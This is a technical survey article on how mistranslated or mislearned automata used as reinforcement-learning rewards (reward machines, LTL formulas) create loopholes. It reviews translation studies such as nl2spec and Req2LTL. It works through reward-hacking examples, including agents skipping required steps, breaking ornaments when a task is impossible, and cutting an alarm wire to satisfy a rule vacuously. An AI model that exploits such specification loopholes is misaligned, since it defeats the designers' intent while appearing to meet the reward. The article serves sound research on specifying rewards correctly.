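# Errors in automata used as rewards: translation by language models and learning from traces

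## Reward machines, temporal logic and the two ways an automaton can be wrong

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events from an environment, changes state in response and gives rewards on its transitions. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent (a program that acts in an environment) improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced a first version in 2018 and set out the idea in full in *Reward Machines* (2020). They reasoned that since somebody has to program the reward anyway, the program might as well have a form that the learning algorithm can read and use.

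Designers at first wrote these automata by hand. Researchers now also use language models to translate them from English, or infer them from recorded behaviour. Either method can produce an automaton that differs from what the designer meant, and the agent then trains on the automaton as written. The difference can be harmless, but sometimes it gives the agent an easier way to earn its reward.

### What the agent maximises, and why it needs memory

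At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, then receives a new state and a reward. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), a reward r that arrives at step t adds γ^t · r to the return, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.9 to the return at step 1 but only about 0.35 at step 10, so training favors policies that earn rewards sooner.

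Standard learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many ordinary tasks break this assumption, and the usual example is OfficeWorld, a simulated building of 12 by 9 squares in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Some squares hold a coffee machine, a mail room or an office, and others hold ornaments that break when the agent steps on them. The task is to fetch coffee and then go to the office without stepping on an ornament. Reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has already been to the coffee machine.

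*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty with a four-step history. The agent starts at column 4, row 6, steps left onto the coffee machine, steps back to the right, and goes down twice to reach the office. It should go left the first time it is on the starting square and down the second time, but a policy based only on the agent's position has a single rule for that square. The agent could condition on its whole history instead, but histories grow without limit.

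A reward machine keeps only the part of the history that affects rewards. The intended reward machine for the coffee task starts in state u0, "no coffee yet", and stays there while the agent crosses ordinary floor or passes through the office. When the agent reaches the coffee machine, the reward machine moves to u1, "has coffee", and gives a reward of 0. From u1, reaching the office ends the episode with a reward of 1. From either state, stepping on an ornament ends the episode with a reward of 0.

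The automaton's only inputs are propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about the current moment, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". The labelling function, which may be code, a sensor or a trained model, decides which propositions are true at each step. The sequence of sets of true propositions from one episode is a trace. The four-step history above, including the starting square, gives the trace (nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office). On this trace, the automaton stays in u0 for the first entry, moves to u1 at the coffee, stays there for the next two entries, and moves to its accepting state at the office. Parac and colleagues sort traces into goal traces, dead-end traces (the episode ended in failure) and incomplete traces. They count a machine as valid for a goal trace if it finishes in the accepting state, for a dead-end trace if it finishes in the rejecting state,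 and for an incomplete trace if it finishes in neither.

Training then works on pairs of environment state and machine state, and the reward again depends only on the present. OfficeWorld has 108 squares and the coffee machine has two working states, so there are 216 pairs. The simplest algorithm, tabular Q-learning, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in environment state s and machine state u. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair infinitely often. The policy is optimal for the machine as written, even if that machine differs from what the designer intended.

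Their method of counterfactual experiences also relies on the machine being readable. For each step the agent takes, the method computes the reward and next state that step would have produced from every state of the machine. An agent that mistakenly enters the office without coffee therefore learns something about delivering coffee later. The same method should speed up learning from a faulty machine, because a wrong transition enters the training data as soon as the agent makes the matching move, whatever state the machine is in.

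### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes LTL formulas, which declare what should happen, from reward machines, which prescribe how to reward the agent. Many translation systems try to produce a formula first and then derive the automaton from it. Four LTL symbols are the most important here.

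- G, "always": "Keep the gate shut for the whole visit."
- F, "eventually": "Post this letter before the day is out."
- U, "until": "Stay on the line until somebody answers." The logical operator requires that somebody does answer, and leaves open what happens after that.
- →, implication: "If the alarm is ringing, the lift is off." The statement counts as true at every moment when the alarm is silent, and it covers a single moment unless a G stands in front of it.

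LTL originally described infinite sequences, whereas training episodes end. The standard reference for the finite version, usually written LTLf, is De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. They cautioned that the logic expresses less on finite traces than one might expect. For example, the formula G F p ("always eventually p") means on an infinite sequence that p keeps recurring. On a finite trace it means only that p is true at the last step, because "eventually p" must hold there too and no later steps remain.

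With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬ornament.

Every such formula has a matching deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite-state machine with one next state for each input. The automaton accepts a trace exactly when the trace satisfies the formula, as *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) states in its definitions. In *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) build the automaton by formula progression. This method splits a formula into a condition on the present step, which the program can check at once, and a condition on the steps still to come. The second condition is the automaton's next state.

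For the coffee formula, a step on empty floor leaves the whole formula still to be satisfied, so the automaton stays in the same state. Reaching the coffee machine reduces the formula to F office ∧ G ¬ornament, and then reaching the office leaves only G ¬ornament. A trace that ends there is a success. A step on an ornament at any point makes the remaining formula false, and no later step can make it true again. The resulting automaton has four states, which correspond to u0, u1, success and failure in the machine described earlier. Larger formulas can produce far more states. For a formula with n temporal parts, Xiao and colleagues give an upper bound on the order of 2^(2^n) states.

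A DFA only accepts or rejects a trace, so it has to be converted into a reward machine before it can supply rewards. According to *Skill Machines* (2022), the conversion assigns a reward of 1 to accepting transitions and 0 to all others. For the coffee task, the episode also has to end at the delivery. Otherwise the trace would stay accepted as long as the agent avoided the ornaments, and the machine would give another reward of 1 at every step.

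Reward machines have the same expressive power as regular expressions, so they can express everything in the coffee task but not tasks that require unlimited counting.

### Two errors, as differences between sets of traces

The intended automaton, A\*, accepts exactly the traces the designer would count as success, and A is the automaton somebody wrote. L(A\*) and L(A) are the sets of traces that A\* and A accept.

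A is over-permissive if it accepts some trace that A\* rejects (L(A) \ L(A\*) is not empty). It is over-restrictive if it rejects some trace that A\* accepts (L(A\*) \ L(A) is not empty). A trace in either set is a counterexample. If both sets are empty, the automata are trace equivalent, even if their diagrams differ.

A single translation mistake can cause both errors. If a translator writes "mail" instead of "coffee", the automaton accepts mail deliveries and rejects the coffee deliveries that were requested. Dropping a requirement makes the automaton only over-permissive. For example, removing the coffee requirement leaves F office ∧ G ¬ornament, which still accepts every intended trace but also accepts those in which the agent reaches the office without coffee.

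### When an extra trace becomes a loophole

A loophole is behaviour that is possible in the environment, earns reward from the written automaton and is not what the designer wanted. An over-permissive automaton accepts extra traces that may be loopholes. An agent that maximises return will exploit one only if it can produce the trace and the trace yields a higher return than the intended behaviour.

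Take the machine without the coffee stage. As an illustrative calculation, with step counts invented for the purpose and belonging to no particular map, let the intended route take 12 steps and the direct walk to the office 5, with γ = 0.9. The intended route is worth 0.9^12, about 0.28. The direct walk is worth 0.9^5, about 0.59. An agent trained to the optimum on this machine never fetches coffee, even though the machine would also pay for a proper delivery. (Toro Icarte and colleagues start the exponent at zero, so their formula gives 0.31 and 0.66. The ranking is the same.)

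More generally, if the extra trace earns r after k steps and the intended one earns R after m steps, the agent prefers the extra trace when γ^k · r > γ^m · R. With equal rewards and γ below 1, this reduces to k < m, so the agent prefers the shorter route. With γ = 1, which some definitions allow, both routes to the office are worth 1 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. A risk of failure at each step would restore the preference for the shorter route. If every step carried a 2 per cent chance of stumbling into an ornament, again an invented figure, the agent would complete the 12-step route 78 per cent of the time and the 5-step route 90 per cent of the time. Moves in OfficeWorld always succeed, so only the discount makes the agent prefer the shorter route there.

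The condition on physical possibility rules out the kind of trace on which the formula F(coffee ∧ F office) and the hand-drawn machine disagree. In such a trace, "coffee" and "office" first become true at the same step. The formula accepts it because "eventually" includes the present, but the machine moves only one state per step and would stay in u1 until another visit to the office. No agent can produce this trace, because no square of the building is both a coffee machine and an office.

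Whether a wrongly accepted trace earns more reward than the intended one can depend on the layout of the map. Suppose a translator loses the order of events and writes F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬ornament, which accepts a visit to the office followed by a trip to the coffee machine. The intended route still takes 12 steps, for a return of 0.28, and the office is 5 steps from the start. If the coffee machine is 5 steps from the office, the reversed route takes 10 steps and returns 0.35, so the agent learns to take it and never delivers the coffee. If the machine is 8 steps from the office, the reversed route takes 13 steps and returns only 0.25, so the agent learns the intended route. Good behaviour on one map is therefore weak evidence that the automaton is right, because the same wrong automaton can train an agent that fails on another map.

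All this assumes that the agent finds the behaviour with the highest reward, which trained agents often don't. One of the methods Toro Icarte and colleagues propose learns separately how to make each transition of the machine happen as fast as possible, so it heads for the nearest coffee station even when a farther one would make the whole delivery shorter. Such a learner could miss a loophole that gives more reward, or settle on an unwanted trace that gives less because it found that trace first.

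### Why over-restriction is not simply the safe side

An automaton that is over-restrictive but not over-permissive never rewards a trace that the designer would reject. That doesn't necessarily make over-restriction the safer error.

The milder harm is unnecessary behaviour. If the machine also requires a stop at the mail room, and the detour lengthens the route to 20 steps, the task is still worth 0.12, so the agent will complete it and remove somebody's mail on every run.

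A worse form makes the task impossible. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which the agent has to visit the coffee machine and the mail room in any order, then the office, while avoiding ornaments. A translator could easily render "the coffee machine and the mail room" as F(coffee ∧ mail ∧ F office), which requires the agent to be at both in the same step. No square contains both, so every policy has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal, including one that tramples the ornaments. The intended machine discourages breaking ornaments only by withholding the delivery reward, so when that reward is unreachable, the agent has no reason to avoid them.

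Designers often add a small penalty per step to discourage delay, and Li and colleagues give an example of a machine that subtracts 1 for every step the agent spends in lava. If the coffee machine also subtracts 0.02 per step (illustrative figures once more, with γ = 0.9), the proper 12-step delivery has a value of about 0.15. If the specification is impossible to satisfy, wandering for ever has a value of −0.18, while walking into an ornament 3 steps away ends the episode with a value of −0.05. The agent's best policy is then to break the ornament, even though the machine accepts no trace that violates the rule.

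### Structure, reward values and labels

Faults in an automaton's structure, meaning its states and the conditions on its transitions, can be very small. Li and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and o3, to write reward machines for four gridworld tasks, with five attempts at each. The models worked from an English description of the reward, a description of the environment and a list of propositions. All of o3's machines were correct. ChatGPT-4o was correct on three tasks but failed all five attempts at the fourth, in which the agent has to visit six objects, red before blue and blue before green. The researchers' own machine for that task has 10 states and 18 transitions, and each of the five failed machines had one wrong transition, which changed the reward function. The researchers graded the machines by hand, which does not show whether an agent trained on one of the five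 would have gained anything from the wrong transition.

An automaton can also have the right structure but the wrong reward values. If the penalty per step in the correct coffee machine is raised from 0.02 to 0.1, the proper delivery has a return of about −0.36, while walking into the ornament 3 steps away has a return of −0.24. The agent therefore breaks the ornament, even though the task is feasible. If the reward of 1 is instead moved from the delivery to the coffee, the agent has no reason to go on to the office. Comparing accepted traces reveals neither error, because both machines still accept the same traces as the correct one.

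The remaining source of error is the labelling function. If a sensor misses an ornament, a correct automaton stays in u1 and still rewards the later delivery. If the sensor reports coffee where there is none, the automaton moves to u1 and rewards an empty-handed visit to the office. In both cases the automaton accepts exactly the label traces it should, but the labels are false. I expect systematic mistakes to matter more than random ones, because an agent can learn to return to a square that always produces a false "coffee" but cannot plan to exploit a detector that misfires at random.

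Even with accurate sensors, a proposition may not capture what its name suggests. In OfficeWorld, "coffee" means that the agent is standing on the right square, and a real robot could stand there without a cup in its gripper. Parac and colleagues' framework requires labels that preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Li and colleagues, discussing reward hacking, concede that a formal language is unambiguous only over its propositions and that ambiguity in the propositions remains a concern.

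Their experiments give some idea of how well agents can learn from an imperfect labelling function. They trained a labelling function on labelled recordings, let agents learn from the rewards that it and a correct reward machine produced together, and then scored the agents with the true labels. In the gridworld, the agents reached 0.94 to 1.00 out of 1 on the three tasks with a single goal. On a simulated robot task, revealing a green box and lifting it, they reached 0.61, though the score alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from wrong labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained a neural network to predict the rewards directly, without an automaton. On the robot tasks, agents trained against that network earned high returns according to the network but close to zero under the true reward. These agents were clearly optimising a wrong reward, but no reward machine was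 involved in producing it.

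## Translating English requirements into temporal logic: nl2spec and the aerospace study

A mistranslated formula is usually still well formed, so it compiles into an automaton without any warning. Most research on translating English into LTL comes from engineers who want to verify hardware, spacecraft or cars against written requirements. They grade the formulas but don't train agents on them, so their work contains no observed case of an agent exploiting a mistake. But the formulas they print are exact enough to work out what an agent could gain from each one.

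### nl2spec: correcting a translation in pieces

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is designed to spare engineers from redrafting a whole formula when a language model gets part of it wrong. The tool prompts the model for a formula and a dictionary that pairs pieces of the English with pieces of logic. For "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g", the dictionary pairs "every" with G, "eventually" with F and "followed by" with →. The user can add, delete or change pairs, and the tool includes the corrected pairs in its next prompt so that the model writes a new formula based on them. The tool also queries the model several times and treats the answers as votes, displaying the most common one and computing a confidence score from the counts.

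To test nl2spec, the researchers asked five experts for sentences that a neural translator would find hard, each using at most five propositions, a to e. The experts supplied 36, at least 9 of them ambiguous, and a translation counted as right only if it matched what the expert had meant. The tool ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on program code, with a minimal prompt containing two worked examples. It got 16 sentences right before any edits. Bloom, an open-source model, got only 5 right in the same set-up. Editing the fragments then repaired 15 of Codex's 20 failures, in at most three rounds each, which brought the total to 31.

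The 31 measures only how often somebody who knows the right answer can get the tool to produce it, because the researchers did the editing themselves and had the experts' formulas to compare against. An engineer who doesn't know the answer first has to notice that a fragment is wrong, and the experiment did not test that. The fragments do help the model, though. Of the 11 sentences that Codex had solved and Bloom had not, Bloom solved 4 once it received Codex's fragments.

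In one simple error, Codex translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), "a and b are always both true", when the expert meant G(a → b). Changing the fragment for "b holds as well" to "→ b" repaired the error.

A hypothetical robot waiter shows how the error would affect an agent. Let a mean "the robot is holding a glass" and b "the robot is moving slowly", and let the robot earn a reward of 1 at the end of a ten-step episode if its trace satisfies the formula. Under G(a → b), the robot can carry the glass slowly to a table, put it down and drive off at full speed. Under G(a ∧ b), it has to hold a glass and move slowly at every step. If it starts with an empty gripper, it fails before it can act, so every policy earns 0. If it starts with the glass in its gripper, it learns to keep holding the glass and moving slowly until the episode ends, because putting the glass down would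 forfeit the reward.

Other failures came from ambiguous English. By "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps", the expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), where ∨ is "or" and X is "at the next step", so b must be true now or one step later. The tool wrote G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Another reader might well expect b at both of the next two steps. The user could fix this translation by editing a fragment, but five other sentences were still mistranslated after three rounds of editing. One was "Once a happened, b won't happen again", for which the expert's formula is G(a → X G ¬b).

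### The aerospace requirements

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from real engineering documents for two spacecraft systems. One system keeps the craft or its solar panels pointed at the Sun, and the other manages thrusters and fuel. The requirements averaged 43.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15.3 in the academic benchmarks, and 63.2 per cent had at least two layers of nested logic. Two annotators translated each requirement independently and resolved disagreements through discussion, and a senior engineer reviewed the result.

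GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 49 of the 112 right (43.8 per cent) when given only an instruction and no examples. DeepSeek-V3 got 34.8 per cent. GPT-4o usually identified the right propositions, recovering 98.5 per cent of those in the reference formulas. Most of its wrong formulas were also grammatical, since 100 of the 112 parsed (89.3 per cent) and about 51 of those were wrong.

The researchers print two of the errors in full. In the first, the requirement is that a navigation system in its "valid mode" will set its output to one of four computations. GPT-4o wrote G(valid → output), where "output" stands for the four alternatives. The reference formula is G(valid → F output), because the system may need some time to decide. Without the F, the formula is too strict, and a system that takes one step to compute its answer violates it.

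The other error concerns the word "unless". While the craft uses two navigation modules, its attitude angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal comes back. Write D for "both modules in use", W for "the angle is the weighted average", S for "single module" and P for "GPS restored". GPT-4o and the reference then read:

- GPT-4o: G((D ∧ ¬S ∧ ¬P) → W)
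- Reference: G(D → (W U (S ∨ P)))

GPT-4o turned the exceptions into extra conditions on the left of the arrow. Its formula checks each moment separately, whereas in the reference, D starts an obligation that lasts until S or P occurs. This makes GPT-4o's formula too permissive. Every trace that satisfies the reference also satisfies GPT-4o's formula, because the reference's "until" requires W whenever D is true and S and P are false. The converse is false because if D becomes false before S or P has occurred, the reference still requires W but GPT-4o's formula does not.

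It is less clear how much this matters in practice. If the craft always runs on either two modules or one, D can only switch off when S becomes true, so the traces on which the obligation lapses too early cannot occur. The remaining difference arguably counts against the reference. Under U, S or P has to become true at some point, so a craft that correctly averages two modules for a whole episode, with no GPS, violates the reference formula. The English "unless" does not require this. An agent able to choose its own modules would have a reason to switch one off before the episode ended if it were rewarded for the reference formula, but not if it were rewarded for GPT-4o's.

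Ma and colleagues addressed this with Req2LTL, a system that has the model build a tree in an intermediate language called OnionL instead of writing a formula. The model first looks for the overall scope of the sentence, such as "always" or "in valid mode". It then splits the rest into smaller clauses, joined by "and", "or", "if" or "until", until each piece is a single fact about a component or variable. Ordinary code checks that the tree is well formed and converts it into LTL using fixed rules.

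With GPT-4o, Req2LTL translated 99 of the 112 requirements correctly (88.4 per cent), and every formula parsed. The nl2spec prompting method, without a human editor, reached 56.3 per cent on the same requirements. Req2LTL's accuracy fell to 65.2 per cent without OnionL, its intermediate language, and to 58.9 per cent with OnionL but a single prompt in place of the staged splitting. OnionL evidently helps little unless the model fills it in one layer at a time.

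All 13 remaining errors came from vague or incomplete English. One requirement was that the control system start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". Req2LTL translated this phrase with F, while the reference translation used X. Under F, an agent could leave the adjustment to the last step of the episode. X is also a guess, since the soonest possible moment may not be the next step. Engineers corrected all 13 errors within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree.

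These results are good, but the test was narrow. The prompts contained examples of patterns common in industrial requirements, and Req2LTL did no better than an earlier system, NL2TL, on short academic sentences. The aerospace data are also confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment.

### Newer models and ordinary prose

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested how well newer general models translate requirements without such machinery. They chose 15 requirements from seven public software documents and gave them to six models, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas in all. The models also had to invent their own propositions. The researchers judged every formula by hand and accepted any that was logically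 equivalent to a correct translation.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The single-attempt column matters more for a reward, because picking the best of five formulas takes somebody who can already recognise the right one.

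Failures clustered on two requirements, neither of which the researchers had rated among the hardest. One allows a manual override except under two named conditions, EMCON and HERO. Only 5 of the 30 attempts at it were right, and they came from two of the six models. Newcomb and Ochoa attribute the failures to implications that point the wrong way. GPT 5-mini, for example, wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

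where a means that automatic mode selection is active, e and h are the two exceptional conditions and p means that the override is permitted. The formula grants the override in normal conditions and leaves the exceptional ones open. If e is true, the left side is false and the implication holds whatever p does. A controller that permits the override at all times therefore satisfies the formula and breaks the requirement. A formula that forbids the override would need p on the left, as in G(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)).

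Under the other troublesome requirement, only the person who started a call can talk, and everyone else can only listen. The models translated it correctly in 8 of 30 attempts. Many formulas covered only the caller or only the listeners. An agent managing the call could let everybody talk if its formula left out the listeners, or stop the caller from talking if the formula left out the caller.

Some models also invented two separate propositions, "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", where one proposition and its negation would do. In a reward machine, each would need its own detector, and the formula would allow both to be true at once, or both false. If the formula requires a retry when "unsuccessful" is true, and that detector misses a failure, no retry is required, even when the other detector correctly shows that there is no connection.

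A lost condition can also make a rule apply too widely. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESTL*, give an example in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that works on continuous measurements and attaches time limits to its operators. The requirement is that if the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse gear, the rear brake signal comes on within 2 seconds. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B, a small open model, dropped the reverse gear:

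G(obstacle → F[0,2] brake).

To satisfy this formula, an agent trained on it would have to brake whenever the radar detects something behind the car, even on a motorway with another car following. Nobody trained such an agent, so this behaviour is inferred from the formula.

### Which way each error moves the formula

A translation that is only over-restrictive is stronger than the intended formula, and one that is only over-permissive is weaker. If a translation has both faults, the two formulas are incomparable.

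In a rule of the form G(p → q), a mistake that makes q easier to satisfy weakens the rule, while one that makes p easier to satisfy strengthens it, because the duty then applies more often. Dropping a condition can therefore weaken or strengthen the rule, depending on which side of the arrow the condition was on. Dropping one of two duties on the right leaves the agent less to do, while dropping "reverse gear" on the left leaves it more to do.

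| Error | Intended | Written | Written formula is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if" | G(a → b) | G(a ∧ b) | stronger | Cosler and colleagues |
| Missing "eventually" | G(a → F b) | G(a → b) | stronger | Ma and colleagues |
| Lost condition on the left | G((a ∧ c) → F b) | G(a → F b) | stronger | Fang and colleagues |
| "Unless" as an extra condition | G(a → (b U c)) | G((a ∧ ¬c) → b) | weaker | Ma and colleagues |
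| "Eventually" in place of "next" | G(a → X b) | G(a → F b) | weaker | Ma and colleagues |
| Dropped half of a requirement | G(a ∧ b) | G a | weaker | Newcomb and Ochoa |
| Reversed implication | G(a → b) | G(b → a) | incomparable | Newcomb and Ochoa |
| Misread time limit | G(a → (b ∨ X b)) | G(a → X X b) | incomparable | Cosler and colleagues |

The table shows each error in its simplest form, and its classification is derived here rather than taken from the studies. Using the wrong proposition, such as "mail" for "coffee" in the delivery task, is usually an incomparable error.

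Researchers' labels for errors can hide whether an error makes a requirement stronger or weaker. Fang and colleagues classify one error as redundancy, which suggests that the extra text is harmless. The English requires a temperature above 30°C at some point between the second and fourth hours. The model's formula, with times in minutes, includes the much stronger requirement G[120,240](T > 30), which means the temperature must stay above 30°C for those entire two hours. In another of their examples, the model replaced "remains less than 0.3" with "is less than 0.3 at some point", which is weaker.

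Missing brackets can change a formula's meaning as much as a wrong operator. One example in the minimal nl2spec prompt translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b", and the answer is printed as G a → c U b. By the usual convention, G applies only to the a next to it, so the formula means "if a is always true, then c holds until b". It should have been G(a → (c U b)). An agent could satisfy the printed version by making a false at any one step, regardless of what happened to c and b.

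Newcomb and Ochoa's tally gives some idea of which causes are common in newer models. They recorded 137 faults, sometimes several in one formula. The largest groups were missing parts of the requirement (32) and badly formed propositions (29). In another 23 cases, the formula was over-permissive, meaning it could be true even though the requirement had been violated. Only 2 faults were syntax errors.

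### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

An agent can easily satisfy the reversed implication. Suppose the robot waiter's rule comes out as G(b → a), "whenever the robot moves slowly, it is holding a glass". A trace on which b is never true satisfies this formula whether or not a is true. The robot can therefore carry every glass at full speed and collect the whole reward, as long as it never slows down.

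The two formulas accept mostly different traces. At each step, a and b have four possible combinations, and each formula forbids one of them. Over five steps there are 4^5 = 1,024 traces, of which each formula accepts 3^5 = 243. Both accept only the 2^5 = 32 traces in which a and b have the same value at every step. A reward based on the reversed formula would therefore be given for 211 traces that the intended formula rejects, and withheld for 211 that it accepts.

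Even with the arrow corrected, the robot can satisfy the rule by never picking up a glass, because G(a → b) is true on any trace where a never occurs. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. If obeying the rule while carrying a glass is difficult, avoiding glasses may be the best policy. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has a 5 per cent chance at each step of accidentally speeding up while it carries a glass. It earns the reward with probability 0.95^10, about 0.60, if it carries a glass through all ten steps, and with certainty if it leaves the glass alone.

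Adding F a, "the robot holds a glass at some point", would not be enough to get a glass delivered, because the robot's best policy would then be to lift a glass for a single step and put it down again, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The designer wanted a delivery, so either the formula has to include it or the machine has to reward it separately. In the same illustration, if the slow carry is certain to end in a delivery and the robot has to carry for all ten steps, a separate reward of more than 0.4 for the delivery would make the slow carry worth more than doing nothing.

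Avoiding the trigger is sometimes acceptable, as when someone satisfies "whenever you drive, wear a seat belt" by never driving. It becomes a loophole when the designer wanted the triggering event to happen, or when the agent can suppress it in a harmful way. Under "if the alarm is ringing, the lift is off", an agent that can reach the alarm could cut its wire and keep the lift running through a fire. With the correct formula, an agent that can't influence the alarm doesn't have this loophole.

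A misplaced "eventually" creates a similar loophole, and Ma and colleagues' illustration of OnionL seems to contain one. The requirement is that in valid mode, a temperature above 50 eventually leads to a warning light. They describe a tree with the inner "if" underneath "eventually", which in LTL is G(valid → F(hot → light)). The part after F is true whenever the temperature is 50 or below, so an agent could satisfy the formula by leaving the light off and waiting for the temperature to drop. The formula G((valid ∧ hot) → F light) requires the light to come on eventually even if the temperature drops first.

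### What the accuracy scores measure

Published accuracy scores for translation range from under 10 per cent to over 99, and much of that spread comes from how the translations are scored. The strictest method, exact match, compares the symbols. It rejects ¬a ∨ b when the reference formula is a → b, although both are true in the same situations. Logical equivalence tests whether the two formulas accept the same traces, which a program can check. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) scores translations this way, using a tool called Spot.

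Counting only exact matches can give a much lower score than also counting equivalent formulas. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that 34.7 per cent of the model's outputs matched the reference exactly, and 77.8 per cent were correct when equivalent versions were included. A language model judged equivalence from a set of rules, so any mistakes it made affect the higher figure. Terms also vary between papers. In Ma and colleagues' aerospace results, "exact match" means that two experts agreed the formulas were equivalent, while "binary accuracy" in their academic results is a comparison of strings.

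Even experts can mistake a difference in symbols for a difference in meaning. Cosler and colleagues present "a holds until b holds or always a holds" as a sentence that needs a human to decide where the brackets go. The two candidates, (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a), accept the same traces, because if a is true up to some step and always true from then on, it is true throughout. An exact-match score would penalise a translator for choosing the formula that differs from the reference, even though an agent trained on either would receive identical rewards.

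Scoring by logical equivalence also has a limitation, because it gives zero both to a formula that differs from the reference only on traces that cannot occur and to one that rewards doing the opposite of the task. When the formula is used as a reward, the size and direction of the difference matter more than the equivalence score.

Scores also depend on the task. In the experiments in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o reached only 8.3 per cent equivalence without examples and 14.7 per cent with five, mainly because it used proposition names that didn't match the ones supplied. Newcomb and Ochoa let their models choose the names, which avoids this mismatch, but someone must then connect the invented names to sensors.

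Scores for grammar-constrained translation are at the other extreme. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) presents GraFT, a system that tracks the grammar of the formula as the model writes it and blocks every symbol that couldn't legally come next, so the output is always well formed. After training on 2,000 examples, GraFT scored between 99.1 and 99.9 per cent on three benchmarks of commands to robots. When the researchers left out each benchmark in turn from the training data and tested on it, the scores were 63.2, 41.1 and 21.2 per cent, although every formula still obeyed the grammar. The benchmarks are also repetitive. One has 2,130 sentences but only 39 distinct formulas. The constraint can't help with the errors in the table above, because G(a ∧ b) and G(a → b) are both grammatical.

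Reference formulas are sometimes wrong. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) audited four common benchmarks and removed 18 pairs whose formula was incorrect, trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. The change in meaning matters for rewards because X p is false at the last step of an episode. G(a → X p) therefore fails whenever a is true at that step, and an agent would learn to avoid a there. In one benchmark, 76 per cent of the test pairs were exact copies of training pairs. The reference formulas also tended towards lenient readings of the English. For "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", the formula accepts a route that passes through AP2 before AP1, which Saha and colleagues consider contrary to the word "first".

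For current general models on ordinary requirements, the 63 to 83 per cent that Newcomb and Ochoa measured is probably the most useful estimate, though they tested only 15 requirements and expect particular model versions to date quickly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found over 90 per cent syntactic validity in studies of LTL generation, but no study with a semantic error rate below 10 per cent on open-ended tasks. Specialised systems do better on familiar material. Saha and colleagues improved on the previous best system by 8 to 18 percentage points by comparing several candidate formulas and having models resolve the differences. Designers can check formulas before training with this kind of automatic comparison, or by translating them back into English.

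Longer texts remain much harder to translate. Saha and colleagues gave four model-based translators a benchmark of real requirements averaging 9 words, and all four produced formulas equivalent to one another for 86.7 per cent of them. On sections of the Virginia driving code, which averaged 273 words, they agreed on only 25 per cent. Agreement doesn't prove that a formula is right, but where the translators disagree, at least one must be wrong or the text must allow more than one reading. The full NeuroSTAR system produced formulas that met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness for 89 of the 106 laws the researchers reviewed, so it translated at most 89 correctly.

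## LARL-RM: a language model's automaton as a hint, checked against real rewards

Studies of translation compare a formula with a reference that an expert wrote. If the environment already gives its own reward, training can also test an automaton against that reward, because the agent learns by acting which traces earn it. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) built the LARL-RM algorithm around this comparison in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*. LARL-RM asks a language model for a DFA and uses it only as a hint about which traces could earn a reward, never to reward the agent. The algorithm replaces or drops the hint when a real reward contradicts it.

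Neider, Gaglione and colleagues introduced the scheme in 2021 as AdvisoRL, in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, with hints from a human engineer. LARL-RM gets its hints from a language model instead.

### From road rules to a DFA

In the running example, a simulated car can move up, down, left or right, or stay in place. It has to reach an intersection J, turn right there when the light is green and no car or pedestrian is in the way, and drive on to a second intersection b. The propositions are J, b, g (green light), c (car) and p (pedestrian).

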